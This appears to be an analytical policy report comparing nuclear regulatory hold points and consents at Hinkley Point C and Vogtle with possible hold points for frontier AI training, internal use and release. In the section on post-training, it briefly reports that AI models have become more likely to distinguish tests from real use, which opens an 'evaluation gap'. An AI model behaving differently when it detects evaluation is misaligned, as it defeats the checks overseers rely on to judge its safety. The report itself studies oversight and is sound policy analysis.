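# Regulatory hold points and consent to proceed in frontier AI training and deployment

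## What a hold point is, and where one could sit in AI development

A regulatory hold point is a stage in a hazardous project that the developer may not pass until someone with authority agrees, on evidence, that it is safe to go on. Nuclear regulators use hold points during the construction and commissioning of reactors. NNB Generation Company, for example, is EDF's company for building the Hinkley Point C power station in Somerset. In October 2016 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the nuclear safety regulator for Great Britain, barred it from pouring concrete for the station's technical galleries without ONR's consent. These are mostly underground structures that carry cooling water and electricity to the reactors. By December the company had a site licence and was ready to start, and on the 16th it asked for consent. According to ONR's *Commencement of First Nuclear Safety Concrete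 at Hinkley Point C* (2017), inspectors then assessed the design, the company's competence to build it, its compliance with its licence, and its arrangements for security and fire. ONR gave consent for the galleries only in March 2017, and announced at the same time that further hold points would follow, up to the start of operation (ONR 2017).

ONR stopped the work because badly designed or built foundations would make the finished plant more dangerous, even though there was no nuclear fuel on the site that winter and wet concrete is not a radiological hazard. ONR adds in its general guidance that early holds prevent a company from ruling out safer options before anyone has assessed them.

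Nothing so systematic applies to frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their developers' risk management is largely voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legally required. Whether nuclear-style consents could work for such models depends on what a consent is and where in a model's development one could be required.

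### Hold point, consent and safety case

*Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a hold point as a point in a project "beyond which the licensee shall not proceed until released by ONR". Consent is the regulator's formal, written permission to pass the hold point, given after it has assessed the evidence. ONR's power to require consents comes from licence conditions, the legal duties attached to every nuclear site licence, and a company that ignores such a requirement commits an offence. ONR also uses lighter hold points that companies write into their own procedures. These have no statutory basis, but ONR can use its legal powers if a company disregards one. An AI company's promise to hold back a model until it has completed its own tests resembles the lighter kind, except that there is usually no regulator with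 legal powers to use if the company breaks it.

The main evidence for a consent is a safety case, which ONR's *Safety cases* defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. For AI, the equivalent would be a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company writes and owns the case, and the regulator judges whether it is adequate. A good case sets out its own uncertainties and weak points. At the early design stage it consists mostly of intentions, claims and principles, but by the time a plant operates it should contain fully developed arguments and evidence.

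Safety cases can become mere paperwork. After a government-commissioned taskforce called for a fundamental reset, the nuclear regulator ONR announced shorter guidance in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). The guidance is meant to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents that operators use to run a plant safely. Anyone who proposes safety cases for AI is therefore borrowing a tool that its most experienced users are still trying to simplify.

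### Notice, reports, tests, consents and withdrawals

A developer and a regulator can deal with each other in several ways that sound alike but affect the work very differently. The standard conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) include examples of each.

Notification means telling the regulator that something has happened or is about to happen. A nuclear operator must notify ONR if average radiation doses to certain groups exceed a specified level. It must also notify ONR if it intends to reject the advice of its own nuclear safety committee, and give its reasons. That duty does not, by itself, oblige the operator to wait for an answer. (ONR also gives the name "notification" to a formal instrument that it sends to operators. In what follows the word has its ordinary sense, with the developer informing the regulator.)

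Reporting means supplying information on a schedule or on request. For example, operators send ONR the record of each safety committee meeting within 14 days. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a California requirement for AI developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. By the time an official reads an alarming summary, the model may have been in use for weeks.

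Testing produces more direct evidence. ONR can require an operator to carry out specified tests and hand over the results. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models itself. A bad result stops work only if another rule requires it or the developer decides to stop.

The operator has to wait only if ONR requires its consent. In that case, the operator may not begin construction, or move from one stage to the next, until ONR agrees.

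Withdrawal power is the authority to stop or restrict something already under way. ONR may revise or withdraw a consent, halt construction, or order an operator to shut down a plant. After a halt or shutdown, the operator needs ONR's consent to start again, so a withdrawal creates a new hold point. In a recent AI example of such a halt, access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Such an order can work when the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, so for these models regulators have to rely on consent before release.

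### A licence for a company and a consent for a step

ONR grants a company a nuclear site licence for a particular site once it is satisfied that the company has the organisation and arrangements to manage safety there. It can do so long before building starts. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that the applicant does not yet need the safety report that will justify construction and support the first consent. Later hold points typically fall when nuclear fuel arrives, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction, and when the operator makes significant changes to the plant. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* dates that site's licence to November 2012 and its first construction consent to March 2017, more than four years later. A draft licensing guide from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, also describes national law setting one or more hold points within a single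 licensing stage.

Proposals for AI have not always distinguished licensing a company from consenting to a particular act. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates registration and reporting, which let a regulator see what developers are doing, from stronger measures such as "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". Licensing here could mean certifying a company as fit to deploy models, or approving each model before release. Under a company licence, the regulator tests competence once, perhaps with a periodic review, and leaves the company to judge each new model. A consent covers only one act, so the developer has to make its case again for the next.

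### How developers make a frontier model and put it to use

A frontier model is a very large network of simple processing units. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. In pre-training, the developer passes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

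In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on selected examples and rewarding it for good outputs, such as answers that people prefer or computer code that runs correctly. They test the model between rounds of training. A capability evaluation checks whether the model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and a safeguard test checks whether the measures against misuse or loss of control hold up under attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from actual use.

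The developer then combines the model with other software, such as filters, a chat window and tools for browsing or running code. The first users are normally its own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) calls this internal deployment. The uses range from legal and personnel work to research on the next model. This stage can last for months. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

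The developer then gives outsiders access to the model, often in steps. Some customers may get early access for trials, as they did with Fable 5 before Anthropic launched it. In a limited preview, the developer gives the model to a few trusted partner organisations before the general public, usually so they can strengthen their defences. General release opens it to anyone who signs up or pays. After that, the developer may admit new groups, add functions or relax safeguards without training a new model.

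Four points in this sequence are candidates for a hold.

| Candidate hold point | Where it falls | New exposure that begins there |
|---|---|---|
| Training scale-up | Before the start or large extension of a training run beyond what the developer has done before | A model may come into existence with dangerous abilities that nobody has yet measured. |
| Internal use | Before the developer's staff and systems put the model to work | The model can affect the developer's own code, data and computers, and the design of later models. |
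| External release | Before anyone outside the developer and its testers can use the model | Outsiders can misuse the model, and its failures can harm people beyond the company. |
| Expanded access | Before a later widening of users or functions, or a change of safeguards | More people, or the same people under looser limits, can reach abilities that the developer had held back. |

Under these definitions, a limited preview counts as external release once partners use the model for their own work, and a later general release counts as expanded access.

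The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. As Pistillo also notes, Anthropic deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use during late-stage training, and their use broadened over time. A rule that applied only to finished models would have taken effect too late to cover those snapshots. In the year before the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, model improvements also came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so a hold triggered only by the size of pre-training could miss the improvements it was meant to catch.

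External release is complicated because one model can be released in more than one form. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, for general use with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners with relevant safeguards lifted. It also planned to give more cybersecurity organisations access to Mythos 5 and to open a separate programme for selected biomedical researchers, as reported in AiNews' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust-Based AI Access*. Consent to release would therefore have to specify the safeguards and the users as well as the model.

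Existing law applies mainly at the third point. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that developers face few disclosure duties over internal development and use, and that most obligations begin when a system is released externally. Some developers voluntarily run checks earlier. For example, before deploying Claude Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic ran an alignment assessment, which studies whether a model behaves as its developer intends. That is a natural place for a hold point, but a developer's check becomes one only if someone has the authority to refuse consent to proceed.

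Scaling up training is the closest match to pouring the concrete at Hinkley Point C. In both cases, the immediate hazard is small compared with what comes later, but the developer commits money and makes choices that are hard to reverse. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because engineers know a great deal about how a concrete structure will behave before they pour it. Dangerous capabilities in AI models can arise unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues stressed, so a safety case written before a training run would rely heavily on forecasts and on the developer's promises about what it will do if those forecasts are wrong.

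### Six questions for every case

The word "approval" covers very different arrangements, so the nuclear projects, laws, proposals and AI releases need the same questions put to them.

1. Which step has to wait? The wording can be slippery. Stix and colleagues found that in most of the cases they examined "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.
2. Who decides? At Hinkley Point C the company's board approved the concrete on 30 November 2016, before ONR received the request, so the project had an internal decision and an external one.
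3. On what evidence? The developer's own tests, an outside body's tests and a full safety case put quite different burdens on both sides.
4. By what standard? British nuclear law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that it was not clear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".
5. Within what time? ONR typically advises operators to plan for three months, depending on the scope and quality of what they submit.
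6. What happens if the regulator has not decided when the time runs out? This is the default on expiry. Under ONR's consent conditions silence changes nothing and the operator keeps waiting. A rule that lets the developer go ahead after a deadline gives the regulator a period in which to object, and if the regulator is short of staff the period may pass without anyone having looked at the evidence.

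## Hinkley Point C: consent at each stage of building a reactor

Hinkley Point C will have two EPRs, a type of pressurised water reactor. The licensee, NNB Generation Company (NNB), had to divide construction into stages and manage its own hold points between them. ONR chose some of those hold points and required NNB to get its permission as well before continuing. ONR's published assessments show what evidence it wanted at each of these points and, in several cases, how long it took to respond.

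### Who sets the hold points

Licence Condition 19 covers the construction or installation of any new plant that may affect safety. Under paragraph 19(1), the licensee must make and follow adequate arrangements to control the work. Under paragraph 19(4), these arrangements must split the work into stages where appropriate and provide for documents that justify the safety of the work.

NNB has a procedure for defining, managing and releasing key hold points, which it places where poor design or workmanship would sharply increase the risk to nuclear safety. For each one, it writes down in advance what it expects to have finished before work can continue. A manager collects the evidence and an internal hold point panel reviews it. The most important hold points, which NNB calls primary, also need its board's approval. Unfinished items go into a residual action plan, and the company must complete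 them before the work starts.

ONR can require its own permission at a hold point by two legal routes. Under 19(4), it issues a formal document called a specification, after which NNB may not begin the stage without ONR's consent. Under 19(1), it uses a power that NNB wrote into its own procedure, and the permission is called an agreement. NNB has to wait in both cases. An agreement lacks the statutory force of a consent, but ONR often prefers agreements because it finds the statutory route inflexible and more than many activities need.

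This preference developed over time. In ONR's *Licence Condition Compliance Arrangements Intervention* (2013), inspectors expected to demand agreements only "as a last resort", if NNB was failing to control construction. By December 2016, ONR had demanded one for the pumping station simply because the gap between two consents would be long. ONR's March 2026 inspection guide, *LC19*, notes that most permissions under the condition now come through licensees' own arrangements. ONR can also release minor hold points by email or in meeting minutes.

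Licence Condition 20, one of two further conditions that apply after a stage has begun, covers changes to the design of a plant under construction. Without it, a licensee could get consent for one design and build another. The licensee must classify each change by its importance to safety, and ONR can require consent before the licensee makes the change or moves from one stage of it to the next. ONR said in a presentation from about 2020 that it would generally use this power only for the most significant changes.

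Licence Condition 21 covers commissioning, the testing that brings a newly built plant into operation. Its stages work like those of construction, but the evidence is different. The licensee must appoint qualified people to control, witness and record the tests. It may not operate the plant, except to commission it, until it has considered the test results and a safety case that accounts for every relevant change since construction began. ONR can require the licensee to submit that safety case and can forbid operation until ONR consents.

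### The first concrete and the pumping station

In October 2016 ONR specified two consents for unit 1, the first of the two reactors, one for the first nuclear safety concrete, in the technical galleries, and one for the raft beneath the reactor. When NNB asked to pour the gallery concrete that December, ONR (2017) also assessed the company's organisational readiness, which it split into 17 streams of work, including training, oversight and suppliers. It also checked that NNB had secure tenure of the whole site and an approved plan to pay for decommissioning.

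ONR consented on 7 March 2017, but the early work went badly enough for NNB and ONR to carry out separate investigations. NNB had to write an improvement plan, and ONR opened three formal issues to make sure the company made the most important improvements. ONR closed all three before deciding whether to consent to the raft. Months of assessment had not prevented poor management of the first pours, but NNB still needed consent for the raft, a much more important structure, and this gave it a strong reason to fix the problems.

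The pumping station came between the two. It supplies filtered sea water to the cooling systems, and one of ONR's main concerns was its size. Later design work might show that the reactor needed more cooling water, and a concrete building too small for the larger flow could rule out a safer cooling system.

ONR (2018) also found NNB's first draft of its release conditions for the pumping station inadequate, and NNB improved the draft. The ONR inspector completed a first draft of the assessment on 23 May 2018, a week before NNB made its formal request on 30 May. ONR agreed to the request on 26 July. Much of the argument between a regulator and a company takes place before the formal request, so a record of only approvals does not mean that ONR accepted whatever NNB offered.

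### One decision in full: the raft under unit 1

The reactor building, the fuel building and four blocks of electrical and safety equipment stand on one cross-shaped slab of reinforced concrete, called the raft. It covers about 6,800 square metres and is typically four metres thick under the reactor. Once in place, the raft limits how the buildings will respond to an earthquake and how much space there is for equipment. ONR (2018) set out in a 38-page assessment why NNB could start pouring it.

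NNB's main safety document, the third version of its pre-construction safety report, dated from June 2017 and did not contain enough evidence to release the raft. NNB therefore wrote a Nuclear Island Concrete Report, which added the safety justification and the civil engineering evidence then available. A further report covered spent fuel storage, because NNB had switched to dry storage. NNB sent these reports to ONR with the records of its own review, including meeting minutes and a statement from its internal assurance team.

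That internal review had taken most of the year. In January 2018 the hold point panel endorsed a list of 57 expectations, and the board approved it in June. The assurance team, which checks the project independently of the people running it, reviewed the project's readiness in August and demanded several more actions. On 9 October the evidence went to the nuclear safety committee, an advisory body that every licensee must have and that includes at least one independent member. The committee saw no reason to advise against release, provided the company completed the outstanding actions.

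On 17 October the panel found that NNB had met 52 of the 57 expectations, and it moved the other five into the residual action plan. NNB reported on 26 October that it had closed those five. On 2 November it told ONR that the board had approved the release.

ONR's inspectors made their own assessment under five themes.

| Theme | What ONR examined | What still needed work |
|---|---|---|
| Design and safety case | Sixteen technical areas, from severe accidents to civil engineering | Some evidence would come only after the pour, including support for three sets of major design changes. |
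| Organisational capability | Quality systems, suppliers, safety culture and project delivery | NNB's arrangements had to keep improving as the work expanded over the next two years. |
| Compliance with licence conditions | Site inspections, the earlier concrete problems and the care of installed equipment | NNB had to strengthen its checks on construction quality as activity increased. |
| Conventional and fire safety | Lifting, traffic, work at height and fire precautions | Site safety rules needed sustained attention as more contractors arrived. |
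| Security and safeguards | Security of the site, staff, suppliers and information | NNB had to show that its plans for physical security would be sufficient as they developed. |

For the organisational theme, inspectors visited a pipe manufacturer in Portugal and Japan Steel Works, which was making parts of the reactor vessel. ONR had too few specialists in ordinary construction safety for a site this size, so it gave legal powers to experienced inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator.

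Before NNB had a licence, ONR had begun a general assessment of the EPR design and listed findings for any future operator to resolve. ONR wanted 118 of these closed before construction of the raft, and NNB had volunteered to close or make progress on another 190. NNB closed the great majority of the 118. For the rest, inspectors accepted the progress so far or agreed to a later deadline.

The more serious uncertainty came from the order of the design work. NNB was fixing the shape of the concrete before confirming everything that would depend on it, and would substantiate some inputs to the structural design only after construction. If one of those assumptions proved wrong, the raft might rule out a safer arrangement. ONR's specialists acknowledged this risk but judged it acceptably small at that stage. They logged the weak points as regulatory issues to follow up after the pour.

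ONR consented because none of the lead inspectors had found a problem serious enough to stop the work, and because NNB appeared to have applied its own release process rigorously. The Environment Agency, which also regulates the site, raised no objection. The consent meant that NNB knew enough to pour the raft, and that doing so was unlikely to prevent it from later reducing the risks as far as reasonably practicable. It did not mean that the design was complete.

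The inspectors usually asked whether something was "adequate", and judged this by sampling NNB's documents rather than checking all of them. No numerical score decided the matter, whereas the US system, as used at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, relies on acceptance criteria fixed in advance. ONR's approach allowed it to deal sensibly with incomplete evidence, but it also makes the decision hard for an outsider to check, because other competent inspectors could have judged the same gaps differently.

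### From concrete to the reactor vessel

The next major hold, in November 2021, came before the bulk installation of mechanical and electrical equipment in unit 1. ONR had once expected to reach it in 2020. It expected around 4,000 workers on the site at the peak of this stage.

Large metal components needed separate holds because much of the evidence about their quality comes from the factories that make them. In early 2018, after NNB found poor performance at a forge owned by the French manufacturer Framatome, ONR required its agreement before the first major part of the reactor's steam supply system could reach the site. Everyone assumed this would be the reactor pressure vessel, which Framatome was making, but the delivery schedule changed and the first part was instead a coolant pump casing, which another company had cast in one piece at its factory in Italy.

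ONR (2022) admitted that the hold would no longer fully serve its purpose of controlling how NNB supervised Framatome's work on welded vessels. NNB added two checks on later Framatome deliveries to its action plan, and ONR drew up a separate strategy for them. ONR had tied the hold to "the first major shipment" although its concern was Framatome, so when the order of deliveries changed, the legal requirement applied to the wrong shipment.

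The casing assessment also shows how a deadline can affect the evidence. Framatome had calculated how well the casing would tolerate defects, but had not yet formally documented the results because of the timetable for lifting the hold. ONR's specialist could not sample the calculations. ONR still recommended agreement in June 2022, partly because NNB's experts had reviewed the work as it went along, and NNB planned a formal review before installing the casing.

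The reactor pressure vessel eventually got its own hold point. The vessel, which will contain the nuclear fuel, is about thirteen metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes. NNB cannot show that the consequences would be tolerable if the vessel failed, so the safety case depends on manufacturing and inspecting it to exceptionally demanding standards.

The hold began when the vessel was due to leave its store on the site. According to ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), the move mainly put workers and equipment at risk, and ONR would probably not have required consent for that reason alone. It decided to require consent in July 2023 because of doubts about how the vessel had been made. When ONR allowed the vessel to leave the French factory in November 2022, some of the work to prove its quality was unfinished. There had been quality problems at the factory, and irregularities had come to light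 in records at Japan Steel Works, where ONR had judged NNB's supplier controls effective in 2018. A formal consent would also let ONR publish its grounds for confidence in such a vital component.

NNB's panel examined the evidence at two meetings in July and August 2024, and an ONR inspector watched the second. In September, another ONR observer attended the nuclear safety committee, which spent 90 minutes on the subject. The company asked for consent in October with twelve of its own actions still open, which it planned to close over the four weeks before the move. ONR intended to follow progress on these actions and issue the consent about a week before the vessel was due to leave its store.

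Inspectors again allowed some work to continue beyond the hold. Six of the 20 points left over from the vessel's release from the factory remained open, but none affected the decision to install it. NNB had to resolve them before hot functional testing, the part of commissioning when it will run the plant's systems at high temperature. ONR also moved the deadlines for 15 of 64 design findings, because the activities they concerned would take place after installation. At both the raft and the vessel, ONR accepted incomplete evidence after checking whether each gap mattered to the next step, and tied the unfinished work to a later date or hold.

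The most important holds on operation still lie ahead. Around 2020, ONR expected commissioning to start in 2021 or 2022 and commercial operation in 2025, each requiring its own permission. It also expected that it would probably require permission before the reactor first sustained a chain reaction. Unit 2 will need its own permissions. By autumn 2026 those dates had passed, and the station was still under construction and not generating electricity. World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point C completes 620-metre tunnel for fish* (2026) reported on 1 October that a boring machine had finished a tunnel for returning fish to the sea.

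### How much of the delay came from waiting for consent

British nuclear regulation has powerful critics, including the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce of 2025. ONR shortened its safety case guidance in response, conceding that some of the paperwork was unnecessary. The dates at Hinkley Point C allow a rough check on a separate complaint about long waits for a decision.

| Hold on unit 1 | Type of permission | ONR set the hold | NNB asked | ONR's decision | Formal wait |
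|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear safety concrete | Consent | October 2016 | 16 December 2016 | 7 March 2017 | 81 days |
| Pumping station | Agreement | December 2016 | 30 May 2018 | 26 July 2018 | 57 days |
| Nuclear island raft | Consent | October 2016 | Early November 2018 | Assessment accepted 7 November 2018 | Less than a week |
| Reactor pressure vessel | Consent | July 2023 | October 2024 | Consent planned for about a week before the move; report published February 2025 | Timed to NNB's schedule |

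The three waits for concrete add up to less than five months, but the project is years late. In 2007, the chief executive of EDF Energy predicted that the company would switch on its first British nuclear plant before Christmas 2017 (Watts, 2026, *Hinkley Point C Is Late*). Measured against that forecast, the three waits account for less than a twentieth of the delay up to autumn 2026.

Consents also don't explain much of the long gap between the site licence and the first concrete. EDF did not make its final investment decision until July 2016, and the government decided to go ahead only that September. ONR set its first holds after that.

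Experience abroad also suggests that British consents were not the main cause of the delays. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by MPs on the next British station to use the EPR design, found that projects with this design had run up to 14 years late and that no comparable nuclear station in the world had been finished on time and on budget. British consents cannot explain delays in other countries, but those countries have nuclear regulators too, so the comparison does not show that regulation in general was harmless.

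The formal wait also leaves out some of the work and delay that a hold can cause. ONR's guidance tells companies to plan their submissions so that the regulator does not hold up the project. For the raft, the formal wait was short because NNB had prepared its two extra safety reports by April and ONR had drafted its assessment by 10 October. NNB still had to produce the evidence, deal with hundreds of design findings and answer inspectors' questions. If the company put off a request because it knew that ONR was not yet satisfied, the table would not include that delay.

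In other ways, the table may overstate the delay. A hold on the pumping station did not stop work on the rest of the site. NNB's own checks also took time, and some would have been necessary without a regulator. Its board did not approve the raft until 2 November 2018, and ONR accepted the assessment five days later. Under its own rules, the company could have started only slightly sooner even if ONR had needed no time.

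Starting an assessment early shortens the wait, but ONR warns its inspectors that becoming involved too soon or too often can compromise their independence and lead a company to believe that the inspectors have accepted an immature proposal. When a project is short of time, ONR may read advanced drafts, but inspectors should not give formal feedback until the company has completed its own review, so starting early cannot remove the wait entirely.

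Very little of the delay at Hinkley Point C came from waiting for ONR's formal decisions. The work needed to satisfy ONR may have taken far more time and money than the waits, and on that point the taskforce's criticism may well be right. Faster decisions would do little to reduce that burden, because ONR would still have to ask for less evidence or NNB would have to produce it more efficiently.

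## Vogtle: criteria set in advance, fuel loading and rising power

Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, units 3 and 4, have loaded fuel, started the chain reaction and raised power in steps, all stages that Hinkley Point C has not reached. Both are AP1000s, a standard Westinghouse pressurised water reactor, and Southern Nuclear Operating Company (Southern Nuclear) runs them. At Hinkley Point C, ONR judged at each hold whether the evidence was adequate. For Vogtle, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead wrote into the licence, before the main construction began, the tests that the reactors would have to pass before loading fuel.

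### A licence with the tests written in

Before 1989, a US company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC okays fuel loading at new Vogtle unit* (2022). A company could finish an expensive plant and then have to wait for the operating licence. A combined licence covers both construction and operation, partly to prevent such unnecessary delays. The NRC issued one for each of the new Vogtle units on 10 February 2012.

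The company has to satisfy a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) instead of going through a second licensing decision. Each entry specifies work to be done and the result it must produce. US law requires the list to be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as the licence and the regulations require. According to NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, which sets out the grounds for letting Southern Nuclear fuel unit 3, the unit's licence originally had 875 entries. Of these, 819 came from the AP1000 design and 56 were specific to the site.

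One entry concerned the coatings of the containment, the leak-tight structure around the reactor. It required a dry film density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot, or about 1,600 kilograms per cubic metre. NRC found one batch at 99.88, which was only 0.12 per cent short, but the minimum was a legal requirement with no margin for error. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024) say in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, an NRC review of the project, that Southern Nuclear had to analyse the batch and justify its use in a report, which NRC staff then had to review.

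Southern Nuclear did the work for each entry and sent the NRC a closure notice explaining how it had met the criterion. NRC staff read every notice to judge whether the explanation was sufficient, but did not repeat the technical work. Inspectors separately checked a sample of the entries and compared some of the notices with the records behind them. If new information undermined the basis for a notice, the company had to send another, as it did for three entries at unit 3.

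The company also had to explain how it would complete any work still unfinished 225 days before the planned fuel loading. It sent these explanations early and asked NRC to review them. NRC did so, although the rules did not require a review. The early reviews exposed some disagreements about what an entry meant while there was still time to settle them.

### The finding that released the fuel

Section 52.103(g) of NRC's regulations sets the hold point before fuel loading. Southern Nuclear could not load fuel or operate the reactor until NRC found that the company had met every acceptance criterion in the licence. Without a decision from NRC, the company would have had to keep waiting, as it would under a British consent.

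On 29 July 2022, Southern Nuclear told NRC that it had completed every entry for unit 3. NRC made its finding, the first of its kind, five days later, on 3 August. For unit 4 the same step took eight days, from 20 to 28 July 2023. The commissioners who head the agency had delegated the decision to their staff in 2013, and NRC's *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022) consists of two numbered sentences above an office director's signature.

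NRC could decide so quickly because it had done nearly all the checking beforehand. Its lawyers and managers had already reviewed drafts of the documents, and its staff had weekly calls with the company about which notices to expect. NRC's internal procedure had allowed up to 17 days. The work over the preceding decade took much more effort. *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts, Southern Nuclear's manager for the criteria, reports 143,000 hours of NRC inspection work on the two units by mid-2022, including indirect work such as preparation and travel.

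After the finding, the criteria stopped being legal requirements. The technical specifications, which are the operating rules in the licence, took effect in their place.

### From first fuel to commercial operation

Southern Nuclear loaded fuel into unit 3 in the autumn of 2022. Before starting the chain reaction, it found leaks and vibrating pipes. The technical specifications would have required the company to move the plant into a different shutdown state for the repairs, then spend time on extra testing to return. These rules were written for a core that had been running at full power, but unit 3's core had never run. The NRC issued an emergency licence amendment in January 2023 and another urgent one in February so that the company could make the repairs without changing the plant's state. For unit 4, the NRC approved start-up rules that avoided the problem.

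| Date | Event at unit 3 | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2022 | NRC finds that the company has met all the criteria | Fuel loading and tests before the chain reaction |
| 2 March 2023 | Southern Nuclear reports that it has completed those tests | Starting the chain reaction and running at up to 5% power |
| 6 March 2023 | First criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction | Low-power tests |
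| 7 March 2023 | Southern Nuclear reports that it has completed the low-power tests | Tests at rising power, up to 100% |
| 1 April 2023 | First connection to the electricity grid | Supply of electricity during the tests |
| Late May 2023 | First operation at full power | Tests at 100% |
| 28 or 29 July 2023 (NRC documents differ) | Southern Nuclear reports that it has completed the tests at rising power | Steady operation at up to 100% |
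| 31 July 2023 | Commercial operation | |

NRC made only the first of these decisions. The licence listed the tests for each later phase, and Southern Nuclear could proceed once it had passed them and notified NRC in writing. NRC had little to do at these points. *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (Gleaves, 2024), an email from an NRC project manager, has the agency's communication plan attached. The plan's template for announcing the first of these notices to NRC colleagues includes the line "No specific response to the subject SNC letter is required". At unit 4, the company sent its last notice on a Friday evening in April 2024 and from then on had authority to run the reactor steadily at full power.

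Unlike with the simple notification described earlier, the company had to pass specified tests first and would have broken its licence by continuing without passing them. But no official had to agree that the results were good enough.

Southern Nuclear had even more freedom during the rise to full power. It paused at 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%, and the NRC plan lists no release between 5% and 100%, so the company decided when to move from one plateau to the next. *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches 100 percent energy output*, an announcement by Georgia Power, one of the plant's owners, says that the site's engineers evaluated the data. Company managers approved the test procedures, and for some tests a safety review committee did too. The NRC told its inspectors to review at least four of the procedures.

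The company could also make some changes to the test programme without asking NRC first. In *Report of UFSAR Chapter 14 Changes to the Initial Test Program*, Coleman (2022) informed NRC of a change in inspection terminology 15 days after Southern Nuclear approved it, within the 30 days the licence allowed.

At every power plateau, operators tested the reactor, its control systems and how the whole plant worked together, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 reaches full power* (2023). *Initial Test Program and Operational Programs Integrated Inspection Report 05200025/2023011* (Davis, 2023) also records tests specific to certain power levels, including a loss of outside electricity at 25% and 50%. At 100%, operators manually tripped the main generator to test whether the controls could stabilize the plant and how it would respond at the turbine's maximum overspeed. During the same three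 months, they also shut the reactor down from a workstation outside the main control room and had to keep it stable for at least 30 minutes. NRC inspectors watched some of these tests, read the results of others and found no violations.

The order of the tests limits the damage that an undiscovered fault can do. The NRC's guidance, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), advises companies to arrange start-up tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. It also notes that design and construction faults are easier to fix if the reactor has produced little power, because fewer radioactive products have built up in the fuel. Giving a few partners access to an AI model before its public release has a similar purpose.

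### The shutdown of 9 July

On 9 July 2023, Southern Nuclear tested how unit 3 would respond to suddenly losing its entire electrical load. The protection system shut down the reactor from 45% power, which was not supposed to happen.

*Licensee Event Report 2023-005-00* (Martino, 2023), the company's report on the event, traces the cause to the turbine's control logic. Valves closed and reopened to control the turbine's speed, as designed, which lowered the pressure in a vessel that removes moisture from the steam. Instruments there calculated the water level from pressure differences, so the sudden change produced a falsely high reading. The control logic then stopped the turbine. This cut the electricity to the pumps that drive coolant through the reactor, and the protection system shut the reactor down because the flow was too low.

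The safety systems worked as intended, and Southern Nuclear corrected the logic with a software change. The company had to notify NRC of the shutdown within four hours (NRC, *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023*, 2023). Less than three weeks later, it reported completing the remaining tests.

None of the 398 criteria in force at the time of the finding could have included this test. NRC's 2013 guidance gives the loss of the full electrical load as an example of something that can't be tested without fuel in the reactor. NRC would have needed another way to catch faults that appear only in operation, however carefully it had written the list.

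### Fixed criteria or judgement case by case

From 2012, Southern Nuclear knew most of what it would have to demonstrate before loading fuel. The NRC published the criteria, the company's notices and its own conclusions about them, so outsiders also had something definite to check, unlike at Hinkley Point C.

Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that NRC did not delay construction unnecessarily. They were NRC managers reviewing their own agency's work, but the dates support their conclusion about the final decision. It is less clear that fixed criteria made that decision faster. ONR decided on the Hinkley raft about as quickly without a list of fixed criteria, because it too had examined most of the evidence before the formal request. The project itself was still slow, with more than ten years between unit 3's licence and its fuel loading. Two reactors of the same design at the V.C. Summer site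 in South Carolina had the same kind of licence, and their owner abandoned them in 2017.

The main drawback of settling so much in advance was having to change it later. By August 2023, NRC had reviewed 195 requests to amend the Vogtle licences, and more than half of these also needed an exemption from part of the certified design. The average review took 164 days in 2013 and 250 days in 2016. Reviews became faster after managers set targets in 2017, and NRC usually decided by the date the company had requested.

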